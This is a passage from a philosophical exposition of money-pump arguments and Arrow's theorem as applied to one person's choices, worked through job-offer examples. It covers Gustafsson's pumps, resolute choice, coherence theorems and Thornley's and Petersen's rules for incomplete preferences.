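The case for this condition is weaker for an individual than for an electorate. One argument for it is that without it, voters can improve the outcome by misreporting their preferences. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes how a voter can help their favourite under the Borda count by ranking its main rival last. Borda reportedly replied that his scheme was for honest people. This argument has little force within one mind, because Nadia's wants can't misreport themselves strategically, though she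 may still deceive herself about what she wants. The condition also rules out using the positions of other jobs to compare two offers, and those positions can be informative. If many jobs fall between the two offers in her ranking by interest, the difference in interest between them may be large.

### How far wants resemble voters

In *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, Kavka (1991) says that the theory of individual choice is commonly considered much less problematic than the theory of collective choice. Arrow's theorem threatens that view if a person's wants are sufficiently like voters. Steedman and Krause (1986) discussed the theorem in relation to the individual decision-maker.

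The analogy is weakest for the condition of unrestricted domain. In *Supervenience and the possibility of coherence* (1985), Susan Hurley considered deliberation in which the criteria are moral values. She argued that a criterion, unlike a person, allows only one ranking of given options, so it makes no sense to require a method that also works for other rankings. For example, a salary of $60,000 could not rank above one of $90,000 on pay.

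Philosophers of science have had a similar debate. Samir Okasha argued in 2011 that Arrow's theorem threatens the rationality of choosing between scientific theories by criteria such as simplicity and fit with the data. Stegenga notes in *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Okasha versus Sen* that each of Arrow's conditions has an analogue in theory choice. Morreau (2015) replies in *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Kuhn Vindicated* that the criteria can rank rival theories in only a few ways, as with Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy, so the analogue of Arrow's unrestricted domain condition is inappropriate.

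Majority rule works when the possible rankings are limited enough. Suppose Nadia has taken a job and only has to choose between 20, 30 and 40 hours a week. Longer hours are better for pay and shorter hours for family, while 30 hours is best for interest, followed by 40. A majority of her wants then ranks 30 hours above either alternative, and 40 above 20. Duncan Black proved that majority rule always gives a ranking if the number of voters is odd and each has a favourite point on a common scale, liking options less the further they are from it in either direction. Nadia's three job offers do not fit on such a scale.

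One might reply to Hurley that Nadia needs a single policy for all her future job offers, and that her wants could rank those offers in any order. But if the policy uses only these rankings, it must treat a $300 difference in salary like a $30,000 one whenever her wants divide in the same way. Versions of the theorem that hold the voters' rankings fixed rely on a similar requirement, that any two pairs of options with the same pattern of support be ranked the same way. Nadia has good reason to reject this requirement if she knows how large the differences are. The theorem therefore applies most strongly to an agent who has only rankings to go on.

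Wants also differ from votes because a person may revise her own wants, while an official may not change the ballots he counts. Nadia can ask whether she cares about the right things. Suppose she learns more about banking and comes to find it more interesting than teaching, though still less interesting than journalism. Majority rule would then rank the bank first, the newspaper second and the school third, and the circle would disappear. But it would be odd for her to take up an interest in banking just to make majority rule work.

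## Money pumps against circular preferences, and what counts as the same option

An academic with a choice of three posts prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship, the associate professorship to the assistant professorship, and the assistant professorship to the full professorship. According to the money-pump argument, someone who controlled the contracts could charge him for each switch until he was back at the post he started with, with less money.

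Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) first told the story in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. A department head notices that an academic prefers the associate professorship to the assistant one, and lets him have it for $25. He then charges another $25 for the full professorship. But the academic also prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, so the department head offers to arrange that for a further sum. If the academic pays again, he will be back in the assistant post with $75 less. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a dean starts him at the full professorship and takes $20 for each exchange.

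Davidson and colleagues also gave a simpler argument, which needs no payments. They held that a rational choice must satisfy maximality, meaning that the agent prefers no other available option to it. None of the three posts meets this condition. But the academic could adopt the more lenient uncovered-choice rule, which excludes an option X only if the agent prefers some other option Y to X and to everything he prefers X to. This rule permits all three posts, but it excludes the full professorship with a fee attached, because he prefers the same post without the fee to that option and to everything it beats. An argument that ends with him paying the fee is therefore harder for him to dismiss.

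### Why an agent that looks ahead escapes

The academic in the story treats each offer as though it were the last. Suppose instead that he holds the full professorship and the dean tells him all the offers in advance. The dean will offer to exchange the full post for the assistant post, then the assistant post for the associate post, and finally, for $1, the associate post for the full post. If the academic refuses any offer, the dean makes no more.

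He can now use backward induction, which means predicting his later choices before making the earlier ones. At the last offer, he would pay $1 to exchange the associate post for the full one. Accepting the associate post at the second offer would therefore leave him with the full post and $1 less. He prefers the assistant post, which he would already hold, so he would refuse. So if he accepts the first offer, he will keep the assistant post, which he prefers to the full post he starts with. He accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and pays nothing.

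The simple pump works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead or doesn't know what offers are coming. Losing money to someone who knows more isn't a sign of irrationality, since it can happen to anyone. To show that circular preferences are irrational, a pump has to work on an agent that knows every offer in advance.

### A pump that charges at the start

Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz designed such a pump in 2020, which Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump. The academic again holds the full professorship, and the dean again announces all the offers. This time, the dean makes the next offer only if the academic refuses the current one.

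| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 to end the dealing | Full post, $1 poorer | He faces offer 2 |
| 2. Exchange the full post for the associate post | Associate post | He faces offer 3 |
| 3. Exchange the full post for the assistant post | Assistant post | Full post, at no cost |

At offer 3, he would choose between the assistant post and the full post. He prefers the assistant post and would accept.

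At offer 2, he would predict this. Refusing would lead to the assistant post, and accepting would give him the associate post, which he prefers, so he would accept.

At offer 1, he predicts that refusing will lead to the associate post, while accepting will give him the full post minus $1. He values the full post's extra prestige at more than $1, so he pays.

He could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing all three offers. He knew this when he paid, and he paid because he had looked ahead.

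Charging at the start also avoids a difficulty with backward induction. In an earlier kind of pump, the exploiter repeats an offer if the agent refuses it, up to three offers in all. To work out what the agent should do in that pump, we have to assume that even after an irrational choice, it would choose rationally and expect to keep doing so. But an agent that has just chosen irrationally has some reason to doubt that its next choice will be rational. In the Upfront Money Pump, the rational choice ends the dealing, so we need only assume that the academic is rational, and expects to remain so, at points he can reach without choosing irrationally.

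The proof is by contradiction. Suppose he could reach offer 3 without having chosen irrationally. He would accept the assistant post there, and he would have known this at offer 2. But he prefers the associate post to the assistant post, so refusing offer 2 was irrational. He therefore can't reach offer 3 without choosing irrationally, and if he reached offer 2 without a mistake, he would accept it. At offer 1, he knows this too, so he knows that refusing would get him the associate post. He prefers the full post minus $1, which he would get by accepting, so refusing offer 1 is also irrational.

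The same design works on a circle of any length, with one more exchange for each additional option. If small changes in wealth don't change the agent's preferences, a longer series of exchanges can make him pay more than $1,000,000. Gustafsson thinks that paying anything for what one could keep for free is enough to reveal the fault, so his argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

### What the argument assumes

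The argument depends on five main principles.

| Principle | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Unexploitability | An agent that knows all the offers in advance does not pay for something it could have kept for free by refusing them. |
| Backward induction | An agent predicts its own later choices and takes them into account when it chooses now. |
| Willingness to pay | An agent that prefers X to Y still prefers X if X comes with some small enough cost. |
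| Decision-Tree Separability | Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, and not on what it could have had earlier. |
| Preferential invulnerability | If certain preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, rationality forbids those preferences in every situation. |

The argument assumes that the academic is willing to pay for a preferred option, which rules out escaping the pump by refusing to pay for anything. This assumption may seem too strong for someone who cares only about things that come in whole units, because losing even one unit might outweigh a slight preference. Gustafsson suggests that such a person could instead give up a small chance of keeping a unit. The exploiter then gains only some of the time, but still risks nothing.

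### Exploiters who never appear

Few people will ever meet a dean like this one. Critics have argued that an agent may therefore reasonably ignore money pumps, or that circular preferences might do the agent more good than harm.

Gustafsson replies that his argument doesn't concern the likely effects of circular preferences. Preferential invulnerability expresses the idea that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which situations they happen to meet. Similarly, a person with contradictory beliefs about a subject that never comes up is still wrong about something. But the comparison is imperfect, because the academic's three preferences are not true or false, and the argument doesn't show which one he should give up. Someone could hold that preferences are rational if they serve a person well in the situations she can expect to face.

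The reply also limits what the argument can support. Even if the argument succeeds in showing that rationality forbids circular preferences, it does not follow that people with such preferences usually end up worse off because of them, since that depends on how often they are offered trades that exploit those preferences.

### An agent that cannot bind its later self

The academic can defend his payment. When he pays the dollar, he cannot make his later self refuse the other two exchanges, so keeping the full post for free is not really open to him, and paying is the best he can do.

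Gustafsson accepts that paying is rational given the agent's preferences. He argues against the preferences themselves, whose circular structure prevents the agent from securing the free option.

Brian Hedden has compared such an agent to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player makes the choice that is best for himself whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Neither is irrational, so perhaps a person's earlier and later selves can also produce a bad result without irrationality. Gustafsson answers that the two players want different things, while the academic has the same preferences throughout and knows what he has already done, so we would expect him to be able to coordinate with himself.

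Johanna Thoma raises the related problem that no single standard of rationality supports both parts of the argument. Backward induction makes sense if rationality means serving one's present preferences among the options still open. Criticising the whole series of choices makes sense if rationality means doing well by one's preferences over everything that was open at the start. Thoma argues that these two standards can conflict. Gustafsson replies that they never conflict for an agent that maximises expected utility, so a conflict counts against the agent's preferences. This reply succeeds only if rationality imposes both standards. Someone who accepts only the first standard can say that the academic met it at every step.

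Arif Ahmed defends a rule called self-regulation, under which an agent avoids, where possible, any choice that might lead to a result it would never pick from the full list. The academic would never pick the full post minus $1 from a list that included the full post for free, so he refuses to pay and ends up with the associate post. Gustafsson objects that this refusal is still irrational by the proof above, and describes a pump that works on an agent following the rule.

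Suppose a draw will give the academic one of the three posts, with an equal chance of each. After the draw, the dean will offer to replace his post with the one he prefers to it, for $2. He will accept whichever post he draws, so he can expect an equal chance of each post, minus $2. If the dean offers before the draw to withdraw for $1, the academic does better to pay. Self-regulation can't prevent this, because he would pick neither the draw minus $1 nor the draw minus $2 from the full list. He prefers the same draw with no payment, which he could have had by refusing every offer.

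Money pumps may also seem to count against consistent preferences. Suppose the dean offers an agent a dollar, then another, without end. The agent may stop at any time and keep the money, but if she never stops, she must give it all back and pay an extra dollar. Each further dollar looks worth taking, even to an agent who consistently prefers more money to less. Gustafsson points out that an agent who looks ahead cannot be required to accept every offer, because accepting the first would then leave her poorer than refusing it. She avoids paying by stopping, but whenever she stops, she passes up a sure gain. Passing up a sure gain therefore can't by itself show that an agent's preferences are irrational.

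### Resolute choice

The academic might decide at the start to refuse all three offers and then do so, keeping both his post and his dollar. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice and argued that it can be rational. A resolute agent carries out its earlier plan even when it would now prefer to depart from it.

Resolute choice, as McClennen understood it, rejects Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what an agent should choose depends only on the options still open to him and his preferences among them. When the academic reaches offer 3, only the full post and the assistant post are still open, and he prefers the assistant post. The principle therefore implies that he should take it, but if his earlier plan also counts, he may refuse.

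Gustafsson distinguishes six things that being resolute could mean. The most direct is that the academic acts against his own preference. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because the preference already takes account of everything the academic cares about. A defender of resoluteness can answer that following the plan gives the academic the full post for free, which he prefers to what he would have had without a plan. But at offer 3 he is choosing between the full post and one he prefers to it, as he did when he made the plan, and no longer between following the plan and having none.

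Circular preferences also make it hard to say which plan he should adopt. His preferences between plans form the same circle as his preferences between the posts they lead to, so for every plan there is another he prefers. He needs something like the uncovered-choice rule to select a plan before he can be resolute about it, although any plan that rule permits will keep him from losing his dollar.

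He might instead change his preferences when he adopts the plan, so that he no longer wants the other posts. This protects his money, but only because he gives up his circular preferences, which is what the argument was meant to show he should do. Or he might make himself unable to accept the later offers, for example by signing a contract. But the original problem did not include that option, and the dean could charge so much for it that the academic would not want it.

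He might instead have a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to act on, for keeping to his plans. Gustafsson replies that if he cares about keeping to his plans, that concern belongs among his ordinary preferences. We should then describe his options as "keeping the full post as planned" and "taking the assistant post and breaking my plan". He can prefer the first to the second even though he prefers the assistant post to the full one when no plan is involved.

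On the mildest version, an agent keeps to its plan only if it does not strictly prefer to depart from it. This does not help the academic, who prefers to depart, but it matters for agents with gaps in their rankings.

### When two options count as the same

If the academic may include his plan in the description of an option, he may include other things too. He could say that he prefers the full post minus $1 to the associate post, but prefers the associate post to "the full post minus $1 when I could have kept it for free". He would then refuse to pay, and his refusal would be consistent with his stated preferences.

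This defence is too powerful. If any difference in circumstances creates a new option, no pattern of choices is inconsistent, because nobody ever faces the same option twice. Davidson and colleagues defended transitivity in a similar way. They considered someone whose preferences seem circular because his valuation of an option changes over time, and proposed treating the earlier and later options as different, which removes the circle. The academic could defend his choices in the same way. Davidson and colleagues saw that each of his choices might come from a consistent ranking that lasted only a moment, so they found it more plausible to treat preferences as lasting dispositions and choices as evidence of them.

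Sometimes, though, a finer description seems right. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, a traveller chooses between staying at home, visiting Rome and going mountaineering. He prefers home to Rome because sightseeing bores him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. His preferences look circular, but the circle disappears if we count staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering as a different option from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. Only the first is cowardly, and he has reason to care about that difference.

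Sen gives the example of a dinner guest who declines the last apple in a bowl out of politeness. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. The second apple changes her choice between an apple and nothing, even though she wouldn't take it. This violates a standard condition on consistent choice, that an option chosen from a larger set should also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. Sen concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent by looking only at the choices. We also need to know what the person is trying to do, or which values and norms she follows.

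One response is to redescribe the guest's options as "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples", which makes her choices consistent. But the same method would also make it consistent to take the apple only on Tuesdays, so we need a way to decide which redescriptions to allow.

Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different if and only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The traveller may treat the two ways of staying at home as different if the cowardice of one is a good reason to prefer the other. If it isn't, they are the same outcome and his preferences really are circular.

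Gustafsson changes Broome's rule slightly, treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. The change matters if some outcomes are so unlike each other that rationality requires a gap, meaning neither a preference nor indifference between them. Broome's rule would still count them as the same outcome, because no preference between them would be rational.

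Gustafsson's rule faces a problem. Suppose someone cannot taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. If rationality requires her to be indifferent whenever she can't taste a difference, then under the rule one lump counts as the same option as two, and two as the same as three. It follows that one lump is the same option as three, even though she may reasonably have a preference between them. Gustafsson replies that she can tell one lump from two indirectly, because one lump tastes different from three and two lumps do not.

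Finer descriptions also create preferences that nobody can test by offering trades. Suppose the traveller prefers mountaineering to "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome". This preference would complete a circle, but no one could offer him that choice, since mountaineering would be one of the alternatives. On Gustafsson's view, the traveller may reasonably care about the cowardice but not about the list of alternatives. We can therefore redescribe the option as "staying at home without being a coward". He could face a choice between that and mountaineering, perhaps if he had already proved his courage on the same mountain, and a money pump would then be possible.

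### What it is reasonable to care about

Both principles depend on judgements about what it is reasonable to care about. Broome's depends on which preferences are rational, and Gustafsson's on when rationality requires indifference. Checking a set of preferences for circles cannot answer either question. Gustafsson acknowledges that his restrictions depart from a purely formal decision theory.

He needs these judgements to block the academic's escape. He argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about keeping to a past plan or about not being money pumped. Merely having made a plan gives someone no reason to follow it. Once the free option has gone, minding its loss is like finishing a bad meal because one has paid for it.

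The academic might object that in the Upfront Money Pump he pays first, when he could still refuse everything and keep his post for free, so nothing has been lost yet. Gustafsson replies that the academic already knows he will later exchange the full post if he refuses to pay, so he should regard the free option as lost from the start.

This is more persuasive for a single afternoon with the dean than for plans in general. Many people care about being someone who sticks to their decisions, and they do not seem confused. If that is reasonable, some resolute agents have consistent preferences once we describe their options fully, and the pump cannot exploit them. It could still exploit the academic as first described, who cares only about rank and salary. So we can apply the argument against circular preferences to an agent only after we have settled which differences between options the agent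 may care about.

### Utility over whole histories

The same issue arises if we describe an agent with a utility function instead of a list of preferences. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah starts from the common claim that an agent who departs from expected-utility theory must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. He argues that this claim rules out less behaviour than it seems to.

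We can see why by giving the academic a utility function that assigns 1 to any complete history in which he does exactly what he in fact does at each step, and 0 to every other history. If he pays the dean $20 three times and returns to the post he started with, that history scores 1, so by this standard he has lost nothing. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

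Such a function describes what the agent does without explaining or predicting it. It is the extreme case of describing options finely, because every difference between two histories counts as something the agent might care about.

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, John Wentworth (2024) replies that the interesting question is whether an agent maximises utility over some specific kind of thing. He considers an agent that moves through a series of states, where each action fully determines the next state and only the final state has value. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state at each time. Wentworth proves that some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally valuable.

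Suppose the academic can move from any post to any other each day for a week, and only the post he holds at the end matters. A policy of always staying where he is is optimal only if the three posts are equally good. If he starts the last day as a full professor, staying is optimal only if that post is at least as good as the other two. The same reasoning applies if he starts that day as an associate or assistant professor.

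The general proof has the same form. Suppose A and B are both available from two states, and a policy chooses A from one and B from the other. If the policy is optimal, A and B must lead to equally valuable final states. The theorem excludes exactly those policies for which a chain of such equalities connects every final state.

The same reasoning applies to the academic's payments. Suppose final states include his money as well as his post, and on the last day he would pay $1 to exchange any post for the one he prefers to it. With the full post and $100, he would move to the assistant post and $99. If his policy is optimal, the second state must be at least as valuable as the first. The same holds for his next moves, to the associate post and $98 and then to the full post and $97. The full post with $97 must therefore be at least as valuable as the full post with $100. His policy cannot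 be optimal if he would rather end up with more money.

This proof involves no exploiter. Wentworth takes this to show that coherence is not really about trades or adversaries, since agents face choices in the world all the time. His result also extends to policies that are only approximately optimal, but it does not cover uncertainty, and he notes that the proof fails if the agent can't observe the whole state.

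The theorem also assumes that nothing before the final state has value. If we may attach rewards to earlier steps, we can reward whatever the agent does, and every policy becomes optimal again. Restricting value to final states may not prevent this either. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* describes a building with two doors and two prize rooms, where both rooms can be reached from either door. An agent goes to room A if it enters by the front door and to room B if it enters by the side door. If only the room matters, the agent must value the two rooms equally. But if the final state records which door the agent used, there are four possible final states, and the agent may value going straight ahead.

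Another commenter points out that even a wish never to use one's little finger could in principle be written as a preference about the world in 2050, given a detailed enough account of where every molecule would be then. The theorem therefore needs descriptions of final states that leave out most of the past, so that different paths can lead to the same state. Wentworth accepts that the theorem is substantial only when an agent's choices are far removed from the things it values. Circular choices are a failure for an agent that cares only about the final state. But the theorem gives no reason to care only about that, and someone who wants to keep her promises or avoid cowardice also cares about the path.

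## Money pumps against gaps in a ranking

The money pumps that work on the academic do not work on an agent whose ranking has gaps but no circular preferences. Nadia, for example, has a gap between the museum job and the consultancy, whether or not the consultancy comes with a $500 signing bonus. Her only strict preference among these offers is for the consultancy with the bonus over the consultancy without it. Anyone who wants to show with a money pump that such gaps are irrational needs a different pump.

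### A pump that permits a loss

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a two-step pump in 1997. Suppose Nadia holds the consultancy's offer with the $500 bonus, and a recruiter who works with both employers tells her in advance about two trades. First he will offer to exchange the consultancy's offer for the museum's. If she accepts, he will then offer to exchange the museum's offer for the consultancy's again, but with a bonus of only $400, and he will keep the other $100. Her ranking has a gap at each step, so maximality permits her to accept both trades. She would then have a worse version of the offer she could have kept by refusing the first trade.

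The academic's preferences required him to pay the dean, which made his pump a forcing money pump. Nadia's preferences only permit her to lose the $100, because she can refuse either exchange without going against any of them. Her freedom to refuse also makes the pump a poor way for the recruiter to earn money. *Money-Pump Arguments* points out that she may stop after the first exchange, and then he has only swapped one job for another.

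It would still be awkward if a rational person were free to give up $100 for nothing. Most writers on the subject agree that Nadia shouldn't accept both exchanges. They disagree about which one she should refuse, and about whether she can refuse it and still keep the gaps in her ranking.

### Thornley's policy

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks Nadia can safely accept the museum job and refuse to go back. He proposes that an agent with gaps should never choose an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Once Nadia has given up the consultancy with the $500 bonus, this policy rules out the consultancy with the $400 bonus, so she keeps the museum job. Keeping it doesn't go against her preferences, because she had no preference between the museum job and the consultancy with the $400 bonus.

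Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can use backward induction. Suppose the policy did require this of an agent that has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The agent prefers B to C, but the policy rules out B because B is worse than A. By transitivity, C is also worse than A, so everything the agent could get by turning down A was worse than A. The agent knew this and would not have turned A down.

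The reasoning extends to any finite number of options. If at least one remaining option is not worse than anything the agent has turned down, the agent can start there and keep moving to remaining options it prefers. By transitivity, each new option is also not worse than anything it has turned down. Since the agent's preferences don't go in circles, it eventually reaches an option that the policy allows and that is not worse than any other remaining option.

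The policy belongs to the mildest version of resolute choice, which could not help the academic but can help an agent with gaps.

As first stated, the policy considers only options the agent has already turned down. Suppose Nadia starts with the $400 bonus, and the recruiter will offer her the museum and then the consultancy with the $500 bonus. If she refuses the museum, she misses the larger bonus, although she has not chosen anything worse than an option she turned down. Thornley later proposed a broader rule, the Caprice Rule, which covers this case. Under this rule, an agent should not follow one sequence of exchanges if another available sequence is at least as good on all its utility functions and better on at least one. The agent may choose freely among the remaining sequences.

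### Whether any theorem requires completeness

Writers on artificial intelligence have often cited "coherence theorems" as showing that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own standards. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and concluded that none of them states this.

The representation theorems assume completeness and do not involve losses. Dutch book arguments do: they show that if an agent's degrees of belief violate the rules of probability, a bookmaker can sell the agent a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But these arguments constrain only what an agent believes, and so does Cox's theorem, which derives probabilities from conditions on degrees of belief.

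The complete class theorem comes closest. A policy, in this theorem, specifies an action for every observation an agent might make. The theorem states that a policy maximises expected utility, for some assignment of positive probabilities to all possible circumstances, if and only if no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. But the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Its proof represents each policy as a list of numbers that give its value in each circumstance, and an agent with gaps in its ranking has no single list of this kind.

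Money pumps are meant to establish completeness, but they need assumptions about rational choice that someone could deny, so Thornley does not count them as theorems. He adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms of expected utility theory rely on completeness. This is true of the full axioms of transitivity and independence, but Gustafsson argues for weaker versions of both without assuming completeness. He argues that preferences should not be circular, and that mixing two options with the same third option should never reverse a strict preference between them.

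One critic claimed that adding a step to the complete class theorem produces the missing coherence theorem. The step says that if an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a pump, and the agent will not object. But this assumes that an agent with no preference between two goods is always willing to trade one for the other. Nadia can trade the consultancy for the museum and still refuse a trade that would leave her worse off than when she began.

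Another objection is that avoiding losses takes more work for an agent with gaps. Thornley accepts that such an agent can do without completeness only if it has foresight, knows what offers are coming and follows a special policy. Someone with a complete and transitive ranking of jobs can consider each exchange separately, and she will never end up with a worse job than her first if she accepts only jobs she likes at least as much as her present one. Nadia, whose ranking has gaps, has to remember what she has turned down. A complete ranking therefore has a practical advantage, but this does not show that a person with a good memory is irrational to have gaps.

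Critics have also questioned the assumption that strict preferences are transitive. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. It first chooses between A and C, and if it takes C, it can later pay one cent to exchange C for B and another to exchange B for A. An agent that looks ahead sees that taking C would leave it with A minus two cents, so it takes A. It would even pay one cent to take A at the start, although it might have taken C if there had been no later offers. The agent would therefore pay to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but pointed out that the agent does not end up with something worse than another option it could have had.

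### Gustafsson's four-offer pump

Gustafsson thinks Nadia's mistake is to accept the museum in the first place, because doing so could lead to something worse than the offer she held and could not lead to anything she preferred. We can call the requirement to avoid such choices "precaution". Once the recruiter offers her the $400 bonus, she can no longer get the $500 bonus, and Gustafsson regards its loss as a sunk cost. According to Decision-Tree Separability, only the options still open matter. Her ranking has a gap between those options, so either choice is rational.

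Precaution protects Nadia from the two-step pump, but Gustafsson designed another pump that exploits precaution. Nadia again holds the consultancy's offer with the $500 bonus. The recruiter announces four offers in advance and makes each one only if she has refused the previous one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consultancy with $400 bonus | She faces offer 2 |
| 2 | Consultancy with $300 bonus | She faces offer 3 |
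| 3 | Museum at $60,000 | She faces offer 4 |
| 4 | Museum at $59,900 | Consultancy with $500 bonus |

These changes are too small to close the gap in her ranking. The museum at $59,900 is worth $86,900 to her if she values an evening at home at $6,000, and $90,900 if she values it at $8,000. The three consultancy offers all fall within that range, at between $90,300 and $90,500.

At offer 4, she has a gap, so she could rationally choose either job.

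At offer 3, accepting gives her the museum at its full salary. Refusing could leave her with the museum at $59,900, which is worse, and could not get her anything she prefers to the museum at full salary. Precaution therefore requires her to accept.

At offer 2, she predicts that refusing will lead to the museum at full salary. Her ranking has a gap between that outcome and the consultancy with the $300 bonus, so she could rationally accept or refuse.

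At offer 1, accepting gives her the consultancy with the $400 bonus. Refusing could leave her with the $300 bonus, which is worse, or with the museum, which she does not prefer. Precaution requires her to accept, so she gives up $100. She could have kept the full bonus by refusing all four offers.

Accepting offer 1 ends the dealing, so Gustafsson can use the same kind of proof by contradiction as in the Upfront Money Pump.

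Like his case against circular preferences, the argument uses backward induction, unexploitability, separability and preferential invulnerability. It also needs five other principles.

| Principle | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | If there is a gap between two options, it survives some souring of at least one of them. |
| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | If a gap survives some souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other. |
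| Irrationality of Single Sourings | An agent that accepts both exchanges in the two-step pump, knowing what is coming, violates a requirement of rationality. |
| Rational Decomposition | If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational. |
| Future-Choice Independence | Whether a choice is rational now does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. |

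Gustafsson treats Weak Insensitivity to Souring as part of what he means by a gap. He needs Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity because the pump sours both jobs.

He uses the remaining principles to derive precaution. If Nadia's beliefs and preferences are rational but she accepts both exchanges in the two-step pump, at least one of those choices must be irrational. By separability, returning to the consultancy is not irrational, so accepting the museum must be. Since the rationality of that choice cannot depend on what she does next, accepting the museum is irrational even if she then stays there.

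Thornley's policy blocks the four-offer pump at its last step. By offer 4, Nadia has turned down the museum at full salary, so she will not accept it at $59,900 and will keep the consultancy with the $500 bonus. Refusing offer 3 therefore cannot leave her with a worse version of the museum job, so she does not need to accept it as a precaution. She will refuse offer 2 because she has already turned down a larger bonus. At offer 1, she can foresee that refusing will lead to either the $500 bonus or the museum at full salary. The Caprice Rule excludes the $400 bonus because she could keep $500, so she refuses and loses nothing.

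The policy conflicts with separability here. If Nadia had no earlier offers and were choosing between the consultancy with the $500 bonus and the museum at $59,900, she could take either. At offer 4 she faces the same two jobs, but the policy excludes the museum because of an earlier offer she can no longer accept.

The comparison with sunk costs is less persuasive here than it was for the academic. Someone who finishes a bad meal because he has paid for it does something he would rather not do. But Nadia needs some way to choose at offer 4, and she could toss a coin. Basing the choice on her earlier refusals instead goes against none of her preferences and saves her from a loss.

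She could also follow the policy as a habit, without believing that breaking it would be irrational. Gustafsson accepts that precaution may seem unnecessary for an agent that is certain how it will settle a later choice between options with a gap between them, but he replies that his argument does not depend on what the agent expects to do. By his argument, even if Nadia is certain she would never accept the museum job at $59,900, she would be irrational to refuse offer 3 because refusing might leave her with that job. This is hard to reconcile with the point of backward induction, which is to act on predictions about one's later choices.

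### Petersen's choice rule

Thornley's policy applies most simply when an agent knows what each choice will lead to. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) builds on work by the philosopher Richard Bradley to develop a similar idea into a formal rule that also covers uncertainty.

In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) argues that rationality does not require preferences to be complete, and therefore does not require them to be transitive. If Nadia likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, transitivity requires her to have a view about X and Z, which she may never have compared. Bradley thinks it is enough that no loop of "at least as preferred" comparisons contains a strict preference, a condition called Suzumura consistency. Preferences can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking exactly when they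 satisfy this condition.

Bradley also proposes a choice rule called Strong Maximality. The agent first eliminates every option that is strictly worse than another, then any remaining option that it ranks equal to an eliminated one. Suppose Nadia can choose between the consultancy with a $500 bonus, the same job with a $400 bonus, and an offer from a second firm. She considers the second firm's offer exactly as good as the consultancy with the $400 bonus, but has not compared it with the $500 version. Ordinary maximality permits her to choose the second firm, but Strong Maximality does not, because she ranks that offer equal to the $400 version, which she has already eliminated as worse than the $500 version.

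Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, extends this procedure to plans. At each point, the agent applies Strong Maximality to the plans still open to it. Among the plans this permits, it avoids any that was strictly worse than another plan it could have followed earlier.

In the two-step pump, Nadia starts with three possible plans, which are to keep the $500 bonus, to move to the museum and stay there, or to move to the museum and return for the $400 bonus. The last plan is strictly worse than the first. If she moves to the museum, Strong Maximality alone would let her return to the consultancy, but Petersen's additional test rules this out because the plan was worse than one she had at the start. In the four-offer pump, the only acceptable plans are those that end with the $500 bonus or the museum at full salary.

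Petersen calls an agent "invulnerable" if its preferences never force it to accept a sure loss and its choice rule never permits it to accept a sure loss or give up a sure gain. He proves several results about agents that satisfy Suzumura consistency.

When there is no uncertainty, an agent that uses Strong Maximality cannot be forced into a sure loss, even if it treats each offer as the last. This is consistent with Gustafsson's argument, because his four-offer pump forces Nadia to lose money only if we add precaution to her preferences. But an agent that treats each offer as the last may still lose money in the two-step pump.

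Dynamic Strong Maximality prevents this too, for an agent that plans ahead. Petersen proves that an agent that chooses an acceptable plan at each point, without predicting whether it will later abandon that plan, reaches only outcomes that were acceptable at the start and will not later reject the rest of a plan it has adopted. The result also holds under uncertainty if the probability of each event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

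Petersen proves a similar result without that restriction for agents that use backward induction, so it covers cases where someone predicts the agent's later choice and acts on the prediction beforehand. Strong Maximality alone is not enough for this kind of agent. These results concern agents whose preferences have gaps but who assign precise probabilities to events.

The theorems show that an agent can have gaps in its ranking without being liable to follow a plan it considers worse than another. They don't show that it is rational to use the rule, which violates separability by considering options that are no longer open. They also assume the agent's preferences between uncertain plans, so they don't settle whether an agent with gaps should prefer one gamble to another in certain difficult cases, which is a question about dominance.

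### Drift towards a completion

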